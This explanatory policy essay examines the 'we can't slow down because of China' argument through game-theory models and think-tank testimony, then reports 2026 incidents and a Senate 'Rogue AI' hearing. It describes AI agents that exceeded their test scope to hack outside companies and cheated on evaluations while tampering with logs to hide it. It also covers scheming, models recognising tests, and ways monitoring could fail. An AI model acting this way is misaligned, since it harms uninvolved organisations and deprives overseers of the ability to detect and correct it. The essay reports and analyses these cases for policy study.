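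In the foreword, the chairmen of two House committees write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while China uses stolen work to close the gap. Two years after the Commission proposed a race, they describe one as already under way and complain that China is cheating.

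## The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China

The House chairmen complained that China was cheating in a race to superintelligence, which takes for granted that the race exists and that America should win it. People who make the China argument seldom spell out the steps that lead from there to the conclusion that the United States must not slow down. It needs four premises:

1. China is racing to build the same systems.
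2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive lead.
4. The leader can control what it builds.

Most of the strategic papers that test these premises are about AGI or superintelligence, not AI in general. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States could stay ahead in chips, military software and commercial AI without racing to build a superintelligence. Senators who say America must lead in AI often mean this broader contest, where the argument for speed is much easier to make.

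### China is racing to build the same systems

The best public evidence for this argument comes from Chinese companies. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The writer concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a typical objection to a moratorium.

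Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Chinese state is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

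This is a good reply to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed its AGI program without documenting a Chinese one. But public conduct is poor evidence about a program a government would want to hide. The China argument also doesn't depend on a government program. If American companies stopped and Alibaba or DeepSeek carried on, a Chinese company would eventually take the lead. This weaker form of the premise is probably true. Rendall and colleagues add that if American officials keep describing a race, Beijing may feel it has to join one.

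### China would not slow down if the United States did

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with him, quotes the remark.

Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose a race, give an example of how a government could reasonably share his view. Suppose Washington is 90 percent sure it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent chance. Washington would therefore build, and a government in Beijing with similar fears would do the same.

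The objection is that loss of control would harm both countries, whichever of them caused it. A Chinese government that believed in the danger would therefore want both sides to stop. It is hard to tell whether China's government does believe in it. The forum post cites a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but its author admits to not knowing what to make of it.

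People who make the China argument often confuse the claim that China would ignore a pause the United States adopted alone with the claim that it would break a mutual slowdown that each side could check. The first claim is very plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. The two governments announced a dialogue about advanced AI only in September 2026, so there is little direct evidence about how Beijing would respond to a serious offer.

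### Whoever gets there first gains a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons and expected those who had it to completely dominate those who did not. One route to such an advantage is AI that improves itself, which would turn a lead of a few months in AI research into an enormous lead in capability.

Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one. The system would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, or that rival could still threaten a retaliation nobody would risk. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against a superintelligence. Others think spies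 would soon erase any lead.

Another, less dramatic objection is that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to an event with several disciplines and argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of competing. If he is right, a slowdown in one area would set the United States back but would not lose it the contest.

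### The leader can control what it builds

This premise usually goes unstated. When an interviewer asked Michael Kuiken of the Commission about losing control of AGI, he answered that he would rather the American government had it. The best defense of the premise is that a lead gives the United States time to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra work on alignment, much as Dario Amodei had told senators that a secure lead would give them room for strict standards.

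The argument that a lead would give the United States time to slow down later is coherent, but it depends on a government that plans in advance to do so. When the time came to slow down, China would be catching up, and every reason for racing would apply with more force than before. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has proclaimed a goal of global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, spoke to senators only of extending the lead.

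### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones, but changing them shows which disagreements matter.

Suppose that leading is worth 10 to a country, trailing is worth −10, and loss of control is worth −100 to both countries. Each country chooses to race or to slow down. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading. If only one races, it leads unless someone loses control. The chance of losing control is 20 percent when both race and 5 percent when both slow down.

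A country's expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by likelihood. When both countries race, each has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, which averages to zero, and a 20 percent chance of losing 100, which brings its expected value to −20. When both slow, the same calculation gives −5. The result for a country that races alone depends on how dangerous that is.

| What the two countries do | Lone racer's risk is 10% | Lone racer's risk is 12% | Lone racer's risk is 15% |
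|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | −20 each | −20 each | −20 each |
| Both slow | −5 each | −5 each | −5 each |
| One races alone | Racer −1, other −19 | Racer −3.2, other −20.8 | Racer −6.5, other −23.5 |

At 15 percent, a country that breaks a mutual slowdown drops from −5 to −6.5, and one that slows while the other keeps racing drops from −20 to −23.5. Mutual racing and mutual slowing are therefore both stable, and each country does best to match what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

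At 12 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore race and get −20, although both would prefer the −5 they would get by slowing together. People who make the China argument usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind.

At 10 percent, a country does best to race if its rival slows, but is slightly better off slowing if its rival races. So in a stable outcome, one country races and the other slows, and each wants to be the one that races. An American hawk might take some comfort from this, because a convincing promise to race could make China slow down. But Beijing could make the same promise, and if neither slowed, each would get a payoff of −20.

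With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma exists only when the lone racer's risk is between about 11 and 14 percent, and no one can estimate the risk nearly that precisely.

Verification matters as much as the level of risk. If the risk is 15 percent, a country that has agreed to slow down should keep to the agreement only if it is at least 70 percent confident that the other side is doing the same. Good but imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence, but a rival's promise alone probably could not. Verification can also help when the risk is 12 percent and each country is tempted to cheat. If the other side would quickly notice and start racing again, a cheater's expected payoff could be close to −20 instead of −3.2.

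The China argument is stronger if trailing China would mean a loss of 30 instead of 10. At 15 percent, a lone racer still gets −6.5, but slowing together now yields −14.5, because someone still ends up trailing. Racing is once again the best choice whatever the rival does. A person who thinks life under Chinese domination would be that bad can accept the same estimate of the danger and still reasonably want to race.

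The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* instead concludes that the fear of losing never affects whether a mutual pause can hold. In its model, a pause means that nobody builds a superintelligence at all, so nobody falls behind. The pause is stable once the risk of catastrophe exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. If winning is worth 10 and the harm is 100, the threshold is about 9 percent. A slowdown that only postpones the contest is harder to sustain than a complete stop, and proposals in Washington often don't distinguish between the two.

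### What the formal models add

The best-known model of an AI race predates the debate in Congress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety precautions, from none to complete. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of precautions.

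The model also includes enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each team reduces its precautions until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. When nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the probability of disaster is 1 − (range of skill) / (enmity × number of teams). With two teams, full enmity, and skill that varies as much as precautions can, the probability is 50 percent. With five teams it rises to 80 percent, and with two teams and half the enmity it falls to zero.

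If the two fully hostile teams know their own skill, or each other's, the risk rises from a half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is behind or level has a stronger reason to cut corners. The finding is mostly a warning about how to design treaty inspections. They could raise the risk by revealing how far each country has got, but they need to show only whether a country is complying, not how good its researchers are.

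Armstrong and colleagues use the single number for enmity to express both how much a team minds losing and how losing compares with disaster. Roussel and colleagues separate the two. They give loss of control a cost of its own, which can be far larger than the gain from winning, as people who warn about it believe. They give each of two countries a choice between pausing and racing with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and find four kinds of outcome:

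- *Both pause*, because the feared cost of catastrophe is so high that racing offers too little.
- *Both race*, because each fears the other's lead more than catastrophe. This is most likely when the two are nearly equal.
- *Either can happen*, depending on trust.
- *The leader pauses and the follower races*, because the follower sees a chance to overtake a cautious rival.

China hawks have the most reason to cite the last of these, since the United States is the leader. It shows that the fear of being overtaken during a pause has some basis, even in a model that its designers use to defend a moratorium.

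Their formulas give figures for these boundaries. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal countries, a safe win counts as 1 and a safe loss as 0. If skill largely decides the winner, a mutual pause can hold once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is more than roughly nine times as bad, each country would pause even if the other raced. When the outcome is less predictable, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The worked example above has a value of 4.5, so a pause would depend on trust if skill largely decides the winner.

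The 15 percent figure is the weakest part of the paper. It is a compromise between surveys of AI researchers' opinions that asked different questions. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

RAND's version is more cautious. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both are likely to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it can't be used to judge a proposal to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the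 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, found that adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

### RAND's five problems

A senior RAND official had already taken the subject to the Senate. On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre testified before the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, which had discussed a pause two years earlier and was now under the chairmanship of Mike Rounds. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, listed these:

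1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's ability to strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power between countries more broadly.
3. It might help people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might become an independent actor, beyond human control, that resists being turned off.
5. The pursuit of it might cause instability, as countries misread each other's progress.

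The fourth problem on Mitre's list is loss of control, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had not named when the same subcommittee asked him in 2023 what kept him up at night. Mitre included it with a rival's superweapon among the problems that should shape defense strategy. He described these as possibilities and gave no odds. His second problem also weakens the usual case for speed, because he told senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first.

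In a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Racing, the clearest example, may protect a country against a rival's wonder weapon, but it leaves less time to learn how to control the system and gives other countries more reason to panic. Because Mitre did not rank the five problems, Rounds and his colleagues could use the list to support either speed or caution.

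*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by two other RAND authors, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. Part of that preparation is making the US AI industry more resilient. This is sensible whatever happens, but it does little to reduce the chance that someone loses control of a system.

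### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't trust each other to slow down, the threat of sabotage might make them do it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack. If each power knows that the other could cripple its bid for superintelligence, neither has much to gain from trying.

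They deny calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable. They also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seemed worse, just as some Americans in the Cold War thought it "Better dead than Red".

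The idea relies on fear rather than goodwill, which is its answer to the claim that China would never slow down. Critics doubt it would work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think sabotage could delay the most advanced projects but not stop AI progress permanently, and they worry that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

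In their paper with Rendall, the same two critics add that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction won't risk a war over it. They might if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, but by then they would have little time to act.

Deterrence, like the emergency powers in the Gladstone plan, depends on outsiders noticing the danger in time. The threat of sabotage might discourage a huge, visible project that openly aims for dominance, but it would not prevent loss of control in a routine test that no rival had reason to attack.

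### Building one's own adversary

Katzke and Futerman address people who want to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if so, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack its rival's data centers before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, none of them promising. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but the data centers are so large that this is unlikely. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Spying presents a similar problem,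 since the United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies got into the project, and keeping them out might provoke an attack.

The other danger is the system itself. If it could defeat any rival's armed forces, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. If Americans lost control of it, they would have an adversary at home that was stronger than China. A decisive lead would also make losing control more likely, because it requires very rapid improvement, which would leave researchers little time to develop methods of control. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to threaten American democracy.

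This is the best reply to the China argument because it uses that argument's own premise about the lead. It doesn't apply to someone who wants American leadership for ordinary economic and military reasons and expects no decisive moment. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so someone who trusts engineers to keep AI under control can accept their reasoning and still not worry about that risk.

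They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which modest verification could resolve. Arms treaties often fail because inspections reveal too much about a country's other weapons. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to separate from the rest of a country's AI, and that satellites could see its data centers. They concede in a footnote that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing.

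The separation is probably harder than they suggest. American companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the same general models that they sell to businesses and militaries, so inspectors would have to decide when a commercial product became a banned project. Because of such obstacles, Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed where treaties fail and would make it more likely that whoever reached superintelligence first knew how to align it.

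### Where the theory stops

In the models, distrust alone does not make a race between two rivals inevitable. The same two countries can face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on the values of a few parameters. A senator who says that America has to race regardless of the danger assumes particular values for those parameters.

The models can't determine how likely a country racing alone is to lose control, how the Chinese leadership weighs that risk, or whether inspectors could detect a hidden project. Most of them also treat each country as one rational player that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that, because American presidents face elections every four years, a government may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. Private companies, which build most of the AI systems, also have rivals of their own.

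Besides its theoretical case, the same paper argues that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would make a stable pause more likely. Its evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump had already revoked.

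## The 2026 incidents and the "Rogue AI" hearing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into the computers of companies that nobody had meant them to attack. Until then, members of Congress had mostly heard about loss of control as a prediction. Now they could ask what had happened, who had known about it, and who should pay.

### What the agents did

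The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises. Senators later heard from Chris Painter, president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. According to Liu, he also said that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face.

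About 7 percent of the agents therefore took part. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of agents at once can end up with hundreds of attackers even if most of them behave. The 700 agents were reading each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent. The figure shows how far one plan spread, and it is a poor guide to how often an agent working alone would do the same.

Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. They tried to interfere with logs and to disguise how they had completed their tasks. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had concluded in METR's August report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Their behavior looks much like the King Midas problem that Stuart Russell described to senators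 in 2023, in which a system pursues a badly described goal exactly as stated, which can happen even if it doesn't seek power for its own sake.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and announced on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside companies since April. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, while a vendor working for Anthropic had given the Claude models a connection they should not have had.

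In the Anthropic cases, the models did not have to break out of anything and may have mistaken the outside companies for part of the exercise, so their behavior is less alarming. The lapse in supervision is more alarming, because Anthropic found the break-ins only when it went looking in July and had apparently gone as long as three months without knowing about the earliest.

The cases involving the US government are harder to assess. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government sites. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) mentions government websites among the systems that companies' models had hacked. Probing a site may mean only looking for a way in, so the two reports could describe different events.

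### Who investigated, and with what access

Much of the public evidence about these events comes from the companies that ran the agents. OpenAI has published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack and announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* called this the least the company could do. METR's investigators provided an outside check but depended on OpenAI for access.

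Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, told senators that METR could investigate only one incident and spend only six days on OpenAI's premises (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He also said that there were several rogue "swarms" and that at least one seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Kokotajlo is hardly neutral, since he resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, but his complaint about access fits with what METR has asked for.

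METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. This would help them find out which part of an agent's training made it likely to act as it did, since logs record only its actions.

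METR has also recorded 44 cases of misbehavior by the big AI companies' agents. Some agents escaped from their tests, some made up results, and others acted against their users' wishes. The list is good evidence that the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Not all 44 cases were losses of control, however, since an operator may easily correct an agent that fakes a result.

### How much the incidents prove

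OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack and had reduced their safeguards. The reduced safeguards explain why the agents were willing to attack computers, but not why they chose a company outside the exercise or hid what they had done. A skeptic can argue that the incident is weak evidence of what ordinary customers should expect, since agents with those instructions and fewer safeguards will look for things to hack, and public products run under tighter limits. But developers will keep testing models in this way because they need to find out how dangerous the models can be.

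Another objection is that the agents did not stay out of control. OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing, so the incident did not test the Gladstone action plan's prediction that a sufficiently capable system would resist being turned off.

The agents' attempts to hide are harder to interpret. OpenAI and METR detected these attempts, but an agent that hid its actions completely would not appear in METR's list or anyone else's. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that policymakers did not know the scale of the problem because companies may never report many of the incidents.

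The evidence is strongest for the fairly limited claim that companies running large numbers of agents can fail for days or months to notice that some are doing serious damage nobody asked for. The incidents do not show that this will get worse as the models improve, because developers may get better at watching them. The witnesses at the Senate hearing in September gave reasons to expect that it will get worse.

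### Congress responds

Some members first treated the breach as a reason to fund more testing. On July 22 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, said it showed that the federal body that assesses frontier models needed adequate resources. An official at the White House acknowledged that extra resources would help, though it was hard to recruit people, according to *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026). A day later, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation and that lawmakers had proposed two bills in response.

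The following week, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, raised the breach at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, then immediately said that AI could design viruses, toxins and biological weapons. Both dangers support her argument for a strong federal testing program, but she did not distinguish loss of control from weaponization.

Pressure for a formal inquiry grew over the summer. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated July 31, asked Congress to open an investigation immediately. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had got out and hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that the letters also called for hearings.

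Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in the second week of September. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes his letter to Sam Altman, in which he wrote that OpenAI had learned of "rogue behavior" and let the agents carry on for weeks before the attack. He called this "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had limited what its outside auditors could examine. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Like the estimates that Gladstone collected, these are the opinions of a few insiders, and they had less support than Hawley's accusation about the weeks of inaction.

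His letter was the clearest sign up to then that a senator had adopted the warning about loss of control as his own view. In 2023 he had mainly worried that a few corporations would control AI, but this letter was about a corporation that had failed to control it.

In a separate letter, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* links the two letters to the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that his employer and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. It also notes that Congress had done little after earlier warnings. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on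 AI development and safeguards, but Congress barely followed up.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16, according to an advance report, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers; Max Tegmark, who leads the institute behind the 2023 pause letter; and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. Hinton and Tegmark had made their views known for years, but Cotra had just spent days examining the evidence at OpenAI, so senators who attended could have questioned someone with direct knowledge of the case. They had only an hour for all three speakers.

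### Five witnesses on September 30

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". It took place before the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Loss of control was thus presented to a national-security committee as a kind of cyberattack, which shaped much of the discussion.

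OpenAI did not send Altman. Its spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The hearing took place a day before Hawley's October 1 deadline for OpenAI to answer the questions in his letter.

Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, began by saying that policymakers needed reliable facts about what researchers had observed. He described the July breach and told senators that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. Agents work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. This works only if the monitors don't share the faults of the agents they watch. Krishnan reports that Painter asked companies and the government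 to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and how often agents misbehave. Several senators supported him. It was the most modest request of the day, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, whose staff proposed the scale that sorts incidents by economic damage. He said researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while it pursues some other goal. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn asked Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. The licensing proposals of 2023 concentrated on tests before release, but OpenAI's agents did their damage inside the company's own testing program.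 Embedded evaluations would cover that gap, and researchers who worked there all year would see far more than METR could in six days. Apollo might do this work itself, which gives it an interest in the proposal.

Hobbhahn also wanted developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have learned a great deal by reading it. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said that nobody had a reliable solution and that training other models to translate looked very brittle.

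Kokotajlo looked furthest ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI, he said, are racing to superintelligence and plan to get there by automating AI research itself. He put the chance of their succeeding by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. They would then run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would be like a board of directors for a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs to explain what was going on. He gave three reasons why people would become worse at noticing misbehavior:

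1. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so their behavior in a test will reveal little about how they behave elsewhere.
2. People are finding it harder to follow the systems' written reasoning.
3. The systems are becoming better than people at hacking, which would help them to cover up what they have done.

The Hugging Face case gives some support to the first reason. Kokotajlo said the agents had apparently gone through alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If that is right, a rule that only required models to pass such tests would not have prevented the attack. His date for automated research is much less certain, and he presented it as a personal guess. Hobbhahn also thought frontier laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

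Kokotajlo recommended that the government force companies to disclose much more, including their incident logs and how much of their computing power goes to safety research. He also wanted it to redirect computing power away from AI research and development, which he said uses about half of the total at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cutting that share to 10 percent, for example, would slow the race to automation and free computing power for safety work, useful products and lower prices. This is easier to enforce than a ban on some future level of capability, because auditors can measure how computing power is used. They would still have to decide what counts as AI research at a company whose AI systems write almost all of its code.

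Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, addressed legal responsibility for harm done by AI agents. He thought victims could already sue for negligence or over a defective product, and that rules against unfair and deceptive practices might also apply. Criminal law is a poorer fit, since hacking statutes often require prosecutors to prove intent, and their drafters had human defendants in mind. He proposed strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company would have to pay even if it had not been careless. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that victims could sue over an agent's attack.

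The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the July breach violated the state's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, testified about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had guided the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment, but the attempt to break into that network failed. He said that AI was making attacks on such systems faster and easier but was not inventing new ways to attack them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* attributes the intrusion to a human adversary, so this was weaponization rather than loss of control.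 Gaudette asked for better sharing of threat information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. Those measures would help a utility against any attacker, human or AI, but would do nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems.

Hawley returned repeatedly to liability. He compared AI to any other product and said of its makers, "if you break it, you pay for it." He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were preparing a liability bill. Liability would give companies a strong financial reason to watch their agents, and it suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim and a defendant able to pay. It is much less useful against a disaster that costs more than any company could pay. Hawley told the hearing he was unsure AI would ever threaten humanity with extinction, so his remedy fits the danger he takes most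 seriously.

Hawley also rejected the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which he saw as an attempt to collude. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development, and companies may need legal protection to agree among themselves to slow down. Hawley's suspicion is reasonable for firms of this size, but if Congress refuses the exemption and passes no rules of its own, each company will have to decide alone whether to slow down while its rivals carry on.

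### The argument over China

Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to President Trump, who had just welcomed AI executives to the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord. Rick Scott of Florida said several times that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and that the United States had to remain competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa, who had pressed the Pentagon in May about rules for autonomous weapons, acknowledged people's fears about AI and wanted stronger safeguards, but she didn't want to fall behind. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

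Gary Peters of Michigan, a Democrat, had much the same worry. He said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because a slower pace would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not set similar limits. He left room for a slowdown that both countries adopt, whereas Ernst spoke as though China's answer were already known. In 2023 Peters had told a hearing that he was no "robot apocalypse guy", but by 2026 he treated both losing control of AI and falling behind China as real dangers.

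Gallego questioned "this whole China hypothesis" and asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents run loose in a society and economy it controls so tightly. Palantir's Shyam Sankar had used China's controls for the opposite purpose in April 2023, when he told senators that Beijing's restrictions on generative models were a reason for America to stay ahead.

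Gallego's argument is good evidence that Beijing would not want to lose control of AI at home. It doesn't show that Beijing would slow its research, because a government can regulate chatbots strictly and still build more powerful systems for its military and intelligence services. But it does undermine the idea that only American companies would ever face limits, and it fits a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma.

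Kokotajlo had another reply, according to LaCasse. He thought that limits on American companies' efforts to automate AI research could also slow China's progress. This is plausible if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, as the Pentagon's Emil Michael had told senators in May, but the argument would not apply to advances that Chinese researchers make themselves.

Democrats on the panel mostly asked for binding rules. Kim said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments from the companies. Richard Blumenthal mocked the White House accord, which Trump had called "morally binding", by pointing out that a company could stop being morally bound. He urged support for the testing bill that he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting and spoke about AI-enabled fraud and harm to children. The subcommittee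 made no recommendations.

### After the hearing

In October, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who had argued against a pause in 2023, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on superintelligence, asking for a national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefense. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), they wrote to him again on November 18, asking for faster work on defensive AI tools and for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Such standards would bear directly on loss of control. Rounds could ask for them without contradicting his 2023 position, because neither request requires anyone to slow down.

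The evidence in the November letter was mixed. The letter cited a report by the Canadian company Cohere that a Chinese-made Qwen model had tried during testing to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China. The attempt might have been sabotage, a flaw or a system acting on its own. The letter also listed rogue AI disrupting banking services. The day before the letter, the top US homeland security official had blamed a recent series of technology failures on aging computer systems and ruled out cyberattacks. One of those failures had interfered with services at JPMorgan Chase. It is unclear whether the senators meant that failure, but if they did, the official's explanation would weaken their case.

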